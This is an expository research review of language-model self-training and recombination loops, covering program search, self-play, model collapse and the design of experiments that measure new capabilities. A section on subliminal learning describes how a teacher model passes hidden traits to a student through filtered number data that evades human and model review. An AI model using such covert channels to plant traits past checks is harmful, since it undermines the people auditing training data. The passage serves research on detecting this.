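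A model can learn the wrong thing even from good combinations. Li and colleagues trained a judge on correct solutions from one family of models and incorrect solutions from another. The correct solutions were longer and more detailed, and the judge learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness. Balancing the sources fixed the problem. Similarly, if the ideas that pass a loop's filter all share a phrase such as "X is really a form of Y", the model may learn the phrase without learning how to find good connections.

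### Deriving consequences and learning new facts

In mathematics, answers follow from axioms, so a loop can find many of them by computation alone. Facts about the world don't follow from axioms, but a model can combine those it has read to form new hypotheses. Suppose one paper reports that a compound lowers the level of a protein in mice, and another that patients with less of this protein have fewer seizures. A model that has read both papers without connecting them could put the two findings together and hypothesize that the compound would reduce seizures.

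Training on this hypothesis could teach the model that the compound is worth testing, which it had not worked out before. But whether the compound helps patients depends on things that neither paper measured, such as whether it reaches the human brain at a safe dose. A clinical trial could settle that but more recombination can't, so the training text has to present the connection as a hypothesis. If the text says that the compound reduces seizures, the model may learn a guess as a fact.

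A loop can also take in new facts from documents. In *SCOPE* (2026), one role writes tasks based on a document that the solver doesn't see, and another writes the marking criteria from the same document. The solver has to retrieve the missing information. The documents can keep supplying the model with things to learn, but they count as outside help.

### Traits that the text never mentions

Model-written text can also pass on traits that nobody can see in it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model receives a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) telling it that it loves cats. It then continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any reply that contains anything else. A student model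 trains on the remaining replies without seeing the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

The effect can reach beyond direct questions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students that train only on numbers and then mention owls when answering everyday questions. The paper places this in a wider group of effects it calls covert influence, where neither human readers nor a model judge can find much trace of the trait in the training data.

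Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. Their experiments mostly used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The trait passed on most strongly when this addition was intermediate in size, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions designed to bring out the preference. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate reached 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

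According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits pass most consistently between models derived from the same original model. A model that trains on its own outputs meets this condition. The paper also describes a method in which the teacher model only helps select existing examples, so a model that judges outputs in a self-training loop might also pass on its preferences.

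Creative prompting could make this a practical problem. If a prompt tells a model to write as a reckless inventor, training on the results without that prompt might make the model more reckless elsewhere, even if the filter removed every reckless idea. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies tested a recombination loop. Reading the training text might not reveal the problem. A better check would be to ask the model unrelated questions before and after training, with and without the system prompt used during fine-tuning.

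## What happens when the loop is repeated

In a single round, a model learns only from outputs it can already produce. The hope in repeating the loop is that a better model will write better outputs, which will train a still better model. Gwern's proposal relies on this, since each idea that passes the critic becomes material for later combinations. The gains could grow from round to round, but they could also fade, or turn into losses as errors build up.

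### Evolving walking robots

Lehman, Jain and colleagues built an early version of the whole loop in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They used Sodarace, a simulation in which two-dimensional robots made of masses and oscillating springs are scored by how far they travel. A short Python program described each robot. A model with 300 million parameters, trained on programmers' edits from GitHub, received a robot's program and a message such as "Changed make_walker function", and proposed an edit.

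To keep unusual robots as well as fast ones, the team sorted them by height, width and mass into a grid of 1,728 cells. A new robot entered the grid if its cell was empty or if it travelled farther than the robot already there. A slow, tall robot could therefore stay until a faster one replaced it in its cell, whereas a single ranking would have removed it.

The team ran the search three times from each of four simple programs it had written by hand. Every run tested 1,024,000 edited programs, and most runs filled a large share of the grid. The team then fine-tuned the editing model on the edits whose programs had been added to the grid, and repeated the search. The tuned model's edits produced working programs more often, and the robots became better and more varied. In early tests, further rounds of fine-tuning showed diminishing returns.

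Lehman and colleagues collected 280,000 programs from nine runs with the tuned model, and 95,000 of them met a stricter standard. They fine-tuned code-writing models on these programs. A sample of 1,024 robots from a trained model was about as good and as varied as 1,024 drawn from the training data. In the last stage, they used reinforcement learning to teach the model to design a robot for a particular terrain, such as a tunnel or bumpy ground. Its design was usually at least as good as the best of 1,024 earlier samples, but the training was unstable and the improvement was sometimes small.

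Lehman and colleagues claim that the original model had never seen this domain in pretraining, because nobody had written Sodarace robots as Python programs of this kind. But Sodarace grew out of a web application with an online community, so the model may have read about such robots. The team also considered it effectively impossible for a model with no experience of the domain to write a valid robot program from nothing, but they did not measure how often it would succeed. The result still looks like an extension of the model's capabilities, because the trained models could write directly what had taken a search of a million edits to find. People supplied the starting programs, and a simulator judged the results.

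Each edit changed a single program, so this loop did not recombine anything. Meyerson and colleagues later put two or three robot programs in one prompt, but they did not retrain the model.

### Training on failed programs

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, ran more rounds with a system called SOAR on the benchmark ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows two to ten pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers trained SOAR on 400 tasks and evaluated it on the 400 tasks of the public test set.

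For each task, the model writes 3,000 Python programs. It then makes 3,000 attempts to repair the more promising ones, using feedback on where their output was wrong. The system submits the top two answers from a weighted vote, in which programs that fit more of the examples count for more.

Most of the programs fail, but SOAR can still learn from them. Suppose a task requires flipping a grid from left to right, and a program flips it from top to bottom. That program correctly solves a different task, whose examples pair the original input grids with the program's outputs. SOAR relabels the program as a solution to that task.

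After each round, Pourcel and colleagues selected up to 50 relabelled programs per training task, half of them from the most accurate and half from the least accurate, and up to 50 successful repairs. They fine-tuned the original model on this material and used the result for the next search. After four rounds with five different models, they pooled the programs from all models and rounds, and fine-tuned each original model again on a selection from the pool. Two further rounds used the test tasks' example pairs but not their answers. These are the shares of test tasks solved:

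| Model | Original, one attempt | Original, full search | Trained on own programs | Trained on pooled programs | After two rounds on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 1.0% | 14.3% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 1.0% | 19.9% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 1.5% | 25.3% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 1.8% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 44.9% |
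| Mistral-Large-2 | 2.5% | 26.3% | 28.5% | 40.1% | 45.5% |

Search alone raised the scores from 1–2.5% to 14–26%. Training on the pooled programs added another 14 to 19 points (10 to 19 according to the paper's introduction), and the rounds on the test tasks added 3 to 5 more. A vote across all five final models reached 52%.

Pooling accounts for much of this. Training on a model's own programs added only 2 to 9 points, though the comparison is inexact because those models used data from one round, while the pool covered all rounds. The 7-billion-parameter model was also learning partly from a stronger teacher, since some of the pooled programs were written by a model with 123 billion parameters. A stronger teacher can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Large-2 had the best score before training and still did 11.6 points better with pooled programs than with its own. Pourcel and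 colleagues found that smaller models sometimes solved tasks that larger ones missed.

On the training tasks, four rounds added between 19 and 27 points, and the gains tended to slow in later rounds. For the 14-billion-parameter model, one round raised the score from 34.8% to 44.4%, about 10 points of its total 24-point gain. These figures are more favourable than the test scores because the models had trained on the same tasks and the researchers had used the known answers to select programs.

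A smaller experiment with the same model compared relabelling with plain self-training. With 3,000 new programs per task and no repairs, the original model solved 29.3% of the training tasks. Fine-tuning only on its correct programs raised this to 34.7%, and fine-tuning on the mixture of best and worst relabelled programs raised it to 36.5%, less than two points more. A model trained only on successful repairs was better at writing new programs than the models trained to write them, solving 39.2% of the tasks.

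Some evidence suggests that the loop extended what the models could do. The original 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 5,200 search attempts per task. After one round of training, it did far better than the original with 12,600 attempts, a budget that matched the total computation. But a task counts as solved only if the right answer comes first or second in the vote. On average, the models produced the right answer but didn't select it on a further 9.5% of tasks. Some of the gain could therefore be sharpening, in which correct programs became common enough to win the vote.

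The benchmark is now nearly solved. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for that model. SOAR's results are still useful because they compare the same models before and after training.

SOAR's programs became less varied on tasks it had solved. On unsolved tasks, variety fell after the first round and then held steady, but Pourcel and colleagues suspect it was too low to sustain progress.

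### Searching with a frozen model

Evolutionary search doesn't require training. Pourcel and colleagues describe FunSearch and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as searching for better programs with a language model whose weights stay fixed. Such a system can make a real discovery, but saving the program it found, like saving a note in Gwern's store, doesn't change the model.

CodeIt (Butt and colleagues, 2024) had already trained a model on relabelled programs, written in a language that people had designed for ARC. It solved 15% of the test tasks. SOAR replaced that language with Python and added the repair step. Pourcel and colleagues suggest that AlphaEvolve could also train its model on its search results, but they did not test this.

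SOAR also leaves crossover, the mixing of two programs, to future work. It mostly repairs one program at a time, and its vote combines answers without creating a new program. It therefore provides good evidence about repeated search and training, but little about whether recombination would add anything.

### Models that write their own problems

People wrote SOAR's tasks, so the number of tasks limited what it could practise. Self-play loops avoid this limit by having a model write the problems as well as solve them.

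*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes Absolute Zero, one of the best-known examples. A single model earns rewards for proposing useful programming tasks and for solving them. The tasks are to predict a program's output from its input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits given examples. A computer runs the code to establish the right answer, so training can't reward a wrong answer to a well-formed task, but the method covers only tasks that code can check.

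R-Zero does not use that check. It writes questions in ordinary language, answers each several times and treats the most common answer as correct. To avoid questions that are too easy or too hard, it trains only on those where 30% to 80% of the answers match the most common one.

*Questioning the Questions* (2026) investigated why R-Zero got worse as it continued. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to check 200 questions from each of five rounds, and the share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The filter made this worse by raising the share of invalid questions in the training data, probably because a flawed question can look like a hard one. For example, "Pens come in packs of 12. How many pens did Ana buy?" has no definite answer, so a model may guess 12 half the time and something else the other half. The question would pass the filter, and the model would learn that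 the answer is 12.

To test whether the bad questions were causing harm, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two matched sets, one with the original questions and one with repaired versions. The two models did about equally well early in training, but by the end the one trained on repaired questions averaged 49.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5 for the other. This shows that invalid questions were part of the problem, although correcting them takes a better judge than R-Zero had.

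*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the question-writer a few examples written by people. The solver then trains on questions of medium difficulty, both human-written and generated. This makes the loop less likely to drift, but it requires some outside help.

Other self-play loops have levelled off instead of declining. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching for information. It reports that its 3- and 7-billion-parameter models peaked within about 50 training steps, and that later rounds added little or nothing.

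By contrast, *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to models that read images, reports progress through five rounds. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds. Its average accuracy after the fifth was 56.6%. If both averages cover the same tests, the model gained about as much per round in the last two rounds as in the first three. Another language model graded the answers, so grading errors could affect the result.

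These systems use different models, tasks and tests, so the results can't show which design lasts longest. But R-Zero's decline shows that agreement among a model's answers can become a worse filter as the loop continues.

### Revising the training set after every round

In *AutoSFT* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), AI agents revise a training set each round, and a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trains on each version. The small model restarts from its original weights every time, so mistakes can't build up in the weights and any lasting progress has to come from the data. The main tests, IFEval and IFBench, measure how well the small model follows instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas.

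A single agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 32 rounds but achieved its best scores in round 9. Every revision changed the proportions of different kinds of example, although the agent used 22 different expressions for this. Gurkan and colleagues found a similarly narrow range of changes when a model repeatedly edited a program.

Round 15 accidentally used exactly the same training recipe as round 9, but it scored 66.2% on IFEval, compared with 67.8% in round 9, and 37.5% on IFBench, compared with 40.0%. These differences must be chance variation. Picking the best of many rounds therefore makes a loop look better than it is, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck.

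He and colleagues then added four agents that studied the same results from different angles: the training data, the failed answers, the course of the training and the history of earlier rounds. Each proposed a change, and a main agent decided what to do. The best IFEval score in 30 rounds was 67.1%, compared with 60.6% for a single agent, which reached 62.4% when given 50 rounds. More varied proposals seem to have helped, though the comparison uses only one run of each system.

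In another experiment, an agent could also request new examples of instructions that were rare in the training set. Many of these instructions combined two requirements, such as repeating the user's instruction word for word while using no commas. A program checked every new example before it entered the set. Adding these examples raised the best IFEval score from 78.2% to 81.6% and the best IFBench score from 49.0% to 52.0%.

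Individual skills improved unevenly. For eight rounds, the small model passed about 40% of the test questions that asked it to repeat the prompt. New examples in round 9 raised this to 75.6%, and it stayed between 62% and 80% afterwards. But the model scored zero throughout on instructions about odd and even numbers of syllables, even after new batches of examples in three rounds. These examples had passed the check, so errors in them probably weren't the cause. He et al. suggest that more examples can't teach a rule the model can't yet follow.

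Even with a perfect verifier, a loop can collect correct combinations of skills and still fail to teach them if the model lacks one of the skills involved. The small model's gains also came from outside help, because a separate model wrote the examples under the agents' direction.

### Model collapse

Repeated training can also reduce quality and variety, an effect known as model collapse. Rare outputs are the most likely to be lost. If a model gives a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 outputs won't include it. The next model, trained only on that sample, may then stop producing it, and later models have no way to recover it. Work by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024 drew wide attention to this loss of rare outputs. This loss would be especially damaging for a loop meant to find unusual ideas.

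How fast errors build up depends on what happens to the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the data in each round with adding the new data to the old. In linear regression, the error of a model trained once on real data is

V = σ²d / (T − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of coefficients and T is the number of examples in each batch. If each new batch replaces the previous one, every round adds fresh noise of the same size, so the error after n rounds is nV. If the batches accumulate, the error levels off.

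A simplified calculation shows why. In round n, the new batch is only one of n equal batches, so its noise shifts the estimate by 1/n as much as it would alone. Squaring this gives an added error of V/n², and the total is

V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

This sum never exceeds about 1.64V. After ten rounds, the error is 10V if new data replaces the old and 1.55V if the data accumulates. After 100 rounds, the errors are 100V and about 1.63V.

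Accumulation works even though real data make up a shrinking share of the total. *Position* (2025), which examines competing definitions of model collapse, explains that this share falls to zero immediately when researchers replace the data, and falls towards zero gradually when they let it accumulate. After ten equal batches, only a tenth of the accumulated data is real. But the original batch stays in the training set, and each later model also trains on outputs from earlier models that had drifted less.

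Other theorists argue that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. An error that settles at 1.64V is bounded, but it is still larger than the error of V from the real data alone. Keeping old data in the loop may therefore stop the error from growing without limit, but not improve the model.

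In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on two statistical problems and on fine-tuning a language model. Replacing the data led to collapse in all three settings, while accumulating it kept the models stable. When the data accumulated but each model trained only on a fixed-size sample of it, performance got worse slowly instead of sharply. This may be the most realistic case, since a developer with a fixed training budget can't train on all of an ever-growing collection.

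None of these three approaches selects the best outputs. Selection can reverse the decline, but Yi and colleagues showed that it then moves the model towards whatever the verifier treats as correct.

### Keeping earlier batches

Accumulation can also help a loop that does select its data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) introduces SynPro, a method for training when human text is scarce. SynPro paraphrases human documents or turns them into other forms, such as questions and answers. When the model in training stops improving, SynPro updates its rewriting models to produce text that should still be useful to that model, then adds a new batch to the training set.

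Yu and Xiong used SynPro to train a model with 400 million parameters for three rounds, starting from 0.8 billion tokens of human text. The model averaged 50.3% on nine tests, compared with 46.8% for a model trained repeatedly on the human text until it stopped improving, and 51.2% for one trained on plentiful new human text. SynPro therefore closed 79% of the gap between training on repeated text and training on new text. It closed 57% when it kept only the latest batch of rewritten text.

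Text from rewriting models that the system kept updating stayed useful for longer than text from a fixed rewriter, which soon lost most of its value as the model in training absorbed it. The system also rewarded the rewriters for staying faithful to the original documents. Without that reward, it closed only 39% of the gap.

SynPro tests how well a new model can absorb human text, not whether an existing model can go beyond that text by training on its own outputs. The rewriters started as OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a larger, already trained model, and other models judged the quality and faithfulness of the rewrites. But SynPro does suggest that a recombination loop should keep its earlier results and change what it generates as the model learns.

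### The argument from recombinant growth

Gwern expects progress to continue, and supports this with a growth model by the economist Charles Jones. In its simplest form, every combination of existing ideas has a value drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the economy uses the best combination found so far. Suppose the chance that a value exceeds v is e^(−v). The best of K combinations then has a value of about ln K. Returns to searching diminish sharply, since going from a thousand combinations to a million only doubles the best value, from about 6.9 to 13.8.

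The number of possible combinations can make up for this. N ideas can form 2^N combinations of any size. If the economy can find the best one, that combination's value is about ln(2^N), or 0.69N. The best value therefore grows in proportion to the number of ideas, even though good combinations are extremely rare. In Jones's model, the number of ideas grows because the number of researchers does, so the economy's exponential growth depends on exponential growth in the number of researchers.

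A daydreaming loop that tries only pairs has far fewer combinations to choose from. In Gwern's store of 1,000 items, the best pair would have a value of about 13.1, and doubling the store to 2,000 items would raise this to only 14.5. These figures assume that the loop tries every pair. If it tries 10,000 combinations per round, the best value is about 9.2 after one round, 9.9 after two and 11.5 after ten, with the tenth round adding only about 0.1. The best value depends on the number of combinations the loop has tested, which grows slowly on a fixed budget, however many combinations are possible.

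Gwern answers that pairs can build on pairs, so the loop can reach larger combinations without trying all of them. This works if a good pair is a sign that larger combinations containing it will also be good. Jones's model doesn't support that assumption because it draws the value of each combination independently, so a good pair provides no information about the triples that contain it. Jones also assumes that the best combination will be recognised when it is found, which the judges of novelty had trouble doing.

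In Jones's model, values come from a fixed distribution, but training can shift that distribution by improving all the language model's later proposals. If each round raised the typical value by at least as much as the previous one, progress could continue on a constant budget.

The experiments show little sign of this. Returns diminished in the robot loop and in SOAR, Dr. Zero levelled off, and R-Zero declined. MM-Zero may have improved at a steady pace, but only for five rounds. The small networks trained by Lee and colleagues kept learning to add longer numbers, and Shin and colleagues' rounds similarly extended the sums and routes their models could handle. In both cases, the models applied a known operation to larger problems rather than gaining a wider range of abilities.

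DreamCoder comes closest to the kind of growth Gwern has in mind, because each function it added to its library made the next one easier to find. But it relied on tasks that people had chosen and on exact checks of its solutions.

Slowing gains do not prove that a loop has run out of new abilities. Scores can't rise above 100%, and models tend to solve the easiest tasks first, so progress on a fixed benchmark usually slows even if the model keeps improving at a steady rate. Lehman and colleagues describe a related problem, arguing that systems designed to keep inventing eventually stop because a fixed environment offers only a limited number of things worth discovering. They propose letting inventions become part of the environment, as the door created a use for keys and keys created a use for lock picks. However, none of their own robots changed the terrain that later robots had to cross.

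## How to measure whether recombination added a capability

None of the loops described so far varied creative prompting, combining and selection separately, so we can't tell from their results what each step contributed. An experiment could vary them separately using one model that writes the outputs, judges them and trains on the ones it keeps. Short programs that edit text would suit this experiment because small editing skills combine naturally into larger ones and a computer can check the results exactly. The check would be used only to measure the outcome, outside the loop.

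### Six versions of the loop

The experiment needs six arms, or versions, which all start from the same weights:

| Arm | Creative prompts | Combining | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No | No | Nobody |
| Plain self-training | No | No | The model |
| Creative prompts only | Yes | No | The model |
| Combining only | No | Yes | The model |
| Both | Yes | Yes | The model |
| Both, random selection | Yes | Yes | Chance |

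A combining prompt would give the model two of its earlier programs and ask for one that uses both. A creative prompt would ask for an unusual approach. Since extra text alone can change what a model writes, a useful seventh arm would replace the second program in the combining prompt with meaningless text of the same length.

Suppose a model solves 40% of the test problems after plain self-training, 44% after self-training with creative prompts alone, 43% with combining outputs alone, and 52% with both. Combining then adds 3 points with ordinary prompts and 8 with creative ones. These two differences are the evidence for recombination. The total improvement over the untrained model isn't, because it also includes the effects of self-training and creative prompts. If training on randomly selected outputs also reached 52%, the model's judgment of which outputs were best contributed nothing.

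The trained arms need equal numbers of generated tokens, training tokens and judgments. Even then, the combining arm can benefit from stricter selection, because combined programs tend to be longer. Suppose each arm may generate 10 million tokens, make 20,000 judgments and train on 1 million tokens. If combined programs average 500 tokens, the model writes 20,000, judges them all and keeps 2,000, or one in ten. If uncombined programs average 250 tokens, it writes 40,000, judges half of them and keeps 4,000, or one in five of those it judged. Asking for programs of similar length in every arm removes most of this difference. The random-selection arm should also run the judge and ignore its verdicts, so that it uses the same amount of compute.

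The token count has to include discarded outputs. When Shin and colleagues compared direct reinforcement learning with a warm-up on joined labels, they counted the tokens spent writing the labels, the tokens in the warm-up examples and every sampled attempt, including those in groups the model learned nothing from. They left out the prompts. A recombination experiment should include them, because each combining prompt contains two earlier outputs that the model has to process. Shin and colleagues also decided in advance which points in training to report, so they couldn't later pick one that happened to score well.

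Each arm of the experiment needs several training runs, because a single run can show a misleading trend. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for two rounds on its own correct text-editing programs, without help from a larger model. On the harder of two test sets, the gain in one run grew from 3.2 points in the first round to 3.9 in the second, but the average gain over four runs shrank from 5.1 points to 2.8.

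### Estimating pass@k

The main outcome is pass@k before and after training, at a large k. Drawing k answers once per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With ten answers, two of them correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 53%. The final score is the average over all problems.

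Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average for any k above 1. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@1000 of 63%. If researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 answers, this estimate would average about 47%, while the unbiased formula would average 63%. But when n equals k, the unbiased formula gives either 0 or 1 each time, so researchers learn little about any single problem from it. Drawing many more answers than k makes its results vary less.

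*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula also requires independent answers. Answers are not independent when a creative prompt has the model write 20 deliberately different programs in one reply. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes a search method with this problem, but argues that the bias is probably small. A safer approach is to treat the whole reply as one attempt and count all its tokens.

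The best sampling temperature depends on the number of attempts, k. For one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, it was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100, because varied answers help most when there are many chances. A test at one low temperature could miss much of what the original model can do. Researchers should choose the best temperature for each model at each k, using problems outside the final test.

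A large k matters because the ranking of two models can reverse as the number of attempts grows, as Yue and colleagues and Strozzi both found. In Strozzi's experiments, training raised the share of tasks solved within eight attempts on the easier test set from 46.0% to 53.0%, but lowered the share solved within 64 attempts from 68.0% to 61.5%. The original model solved more tasks within 64 attempts in all four runs and on both test sets. Meanwhile, the number of different correct programs that the loop collected per solved task had risen from 2.79 to 4.05. Variety in the training data therefore can't replace pass@k as a measure, because a loop can gather more varied examples and still produce a model that solves fewer tasks.

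### Why the budget has to come first

Suppose a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, and after training it succeeds 30% of the time. These are its chances of solving the task at least once:

| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

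With a budget of 1,000 attempts, the original model will probably fail, so the gain will count as extension. With 100,000 attempts, it will almost certainly succeed, and the same gain will count as sharpening. The label can also depend on luck. On 100 tasks like this one, the original model would solve about ten within 1,000 attempts, so researchers would record sharpening on those ten and extension on the other 90, even though training had the same effect on all of them.

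Researchers should fix the budget before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose one that gives the label they prefer. One possible budget is the number of attempts that would use as much computation as the loop did. If the loop used 2 billion tokens, the test has 200 problems and an attempt takes 1,000 tokens, the budget is 10,000 attempts per problem. This choice is partly arbitrary, because a test with 2,000 problems would allow only 1,000 attempts each. Researchers can avoid the label by reporting the success rates themselves, but at a rate of 0.01%, it takes about 100,000 attempts to get ten successes.

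A measure of capability also needs a limit on the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it could solve with unlimited attempts. Under that definition, nearly every problem would fall inside every model's boundary, because no correct answer has a probability of exactly zero, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. In practice, Zhai and colleagues used 64 attempts.

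*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities as still active. The two sides allow models different numbers of attempts per problem. *KARL* (2026) claims that its trained model learned something new because it did better in two attempts than the original did in 16. But a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning either extended a model's capabilities or only sharpened existing ones, depending on the training pipeline, and measured extension at 32 attempts.

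Even with a larger budget of attempts, a model can fail a problem through bad luck. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the original models failed a problem 256 times in 538 cases, and the trained models solved 226 of these. Some of the original models' failures may have been bad luck. A model with a success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of failing 256 times, and a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts. The original model should therefore get a fresh set of attempts at the problems it failed, and only the trained model's advantage over that second result should count.

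A score of zero before training can be misleading when there are few test problems. Strozzi reports that the original model solved none of the test problems for some kinds of task, but each of those kinds had at most five. When tested on more problems of the same kinds, the original model solved between 5% and 38%.

Counting the problems that a model can no longer solve after training helps show how much of a gain is noise. Zhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions by searching documents. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that the original had failed and failed one that the original had solved. On 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would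 occur about 22% of the time, so the evidence that training extended the model's capabilities is weak. Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same training questions is stronger. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

### New combinations, longer problems and other tasks

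If recombination teaches a model to combine skills in general, the model should handle combinations it hasn't practised. Suppose the loop uses 40 editing skills, which form 780 pairs. We could reserve 200 of those pairs for the test and use a program to remove any training example that contains one. Every arm could still practise all 40 skills individually.

Test problems should not be close variants of training problems. In their string experiments, Shin and colleagues put all orderings of the same functions on the same side of the train-test split, so a model couldn't train on one ordering and be tested on another. Zhao and colleagues held out whole categories of skills, because a random split could have put closely related skills on both sides. Longer problems can also contain pieces seen in training, as many of the Bash tests did, so the hardest test would use sets of three or more skills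 in which no two had appeared together in training.

A model may also solve more long problems because it has become better at individual steps. If training raises its accuracy on each step from 80% to 95%, and errors are independent, its accuracy on five-step problems rises from 33% to 77% even if it is no better at combining steps. Researchers can test for this by scoring only problems whose steps the same model can solve one at a time, as Shin and colleagues did for Bash.

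Testing the model on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic puzzles and general knowledge, would show whether training helped or harmed its other abilities. An equal gain in every trained arm would point to a general effect of training, while a gain only in the combining arms would suggest that the model had learned something about combining that it could use elsewhere. As with the search questions, researchers should count losses separately, because an average can hide them.

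Researchers should run all these tests after every round. Gains usually shrink as a score approaches 100%, so Strozzi divides each gain by the distance that remained to 100%. Going from 40% to 50% then closes a sixth of the distance, and going from 80% to 90% closes half. The difference between the combining arms and plain self-training in each round would be the most informative result for the claim about recombination. If that difference kept growing over several runs, the combined examples would be helping the model produce still better ones.

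### Other explanations for a gain

Even with six matched arms, a gain can come from something other than recombination, most obviously a stronger teacher. In *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026), success on some tasks rose from zero, even at the largest k, to as much as 67.2%. The training examples did not originally come from the model being trained, so this apparent extension may reflect outside help. To exclude such help, researchers should list every model that writes, edits, selects or grades the training data, and use the student for all of these jobs. If they need a teacher, they should give every arm the same one. The differences between arms would still measure the effect of combining, but not whether the model could have improved alone.

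Benchmark leakage can make a memorised answer look like a new ability. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from a single contest site. Generated text can also contain test answers, so Alemohammad and colleagues removed samples that shared a run of eight words or tokens with a test question. They also checked whether samples close in meaning to the mathematics test explained the gains. Neither check can find answers that a model memorised in its original training. Test problems written by a program after the training loop has finished avoid most of this risk.

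A model may score higher simply because it formats its answers better, which accounted for part of the Bash model's gain. To control for this, researchers could train a comparison model on easy problems in the required format until it produces well-formed answers as often as the other models. Any remaining difference in scores would have another cause. Researchers could also show the original model a few correctly formatted examples in its prompt.

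Equal training budgets don't prevent a trained model from using more computation during the test. It may write longer answers or, if it has tools, use them more often. Zhai and colleagues therefore measure success against two limits, the number of attempts and the number of tool uses per attempt. For example, a question about the nationality of a film's director may need one search to find the director and another to find the nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts won't supply the missing step. The untrained model should have the same limits, plus extra attempts that use as much computation as the loop did.

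Extra attempts are only useful if someone can recognise a correct answer. One of the models that Chen and colleagues tested found a working program for 77.5% of problems within 100 attempts. When they chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token instead of running the tests, 44.5% worked. Training might be very useful to someone who can't check answers, even if it only made the model more likely to give answers it could already find. Researchers should report both the share of problems solved in at least one of many attempts and the share solved when one answer is chosen without checking.

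People may also supply the important part of the solution by splitting problems into subproblems for the model. Experimenters can check for this by giving the original model the same subproblems during the test, which worked better than retraining in some of Shin and colleagues' tasks. They could also add an arm in which the model splits the problems itself. If the gain disappeared in that arm, it would have depended on people splitting the problems.

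A judge that shares the model's errors is harder to detect. If the model wrongly believes that a certain command sorts numbers in descending order, it may write that command, approve it and train on it. If the same model also graded the final test, the mistake would look like a gain. The final test therefore has to be graded independently of the judge. Researchers should also compare a random sample of accepted outputs with correct answers after every round. If the judge accepted more wrong answers over time, training would be making the model's errors worse.

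Even an exact check can be too weak. Strozzi showed the model two examples of each desired edit and hid the rest. Within 64 attempts, the original model found a program that fitted the visible examples for 79.0% of the easier tasks, but one that also worked on the hidden examples for only 68.0%. He then trained a critic to choose among eight programs. This raised the score by 9.1 points over an ordinary choice among the programs that fitted the visible examples, even though the program-writing model had not changed. Experiments should therefore score the generator separately from whatever selects its answers.

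### Measuring new ideas

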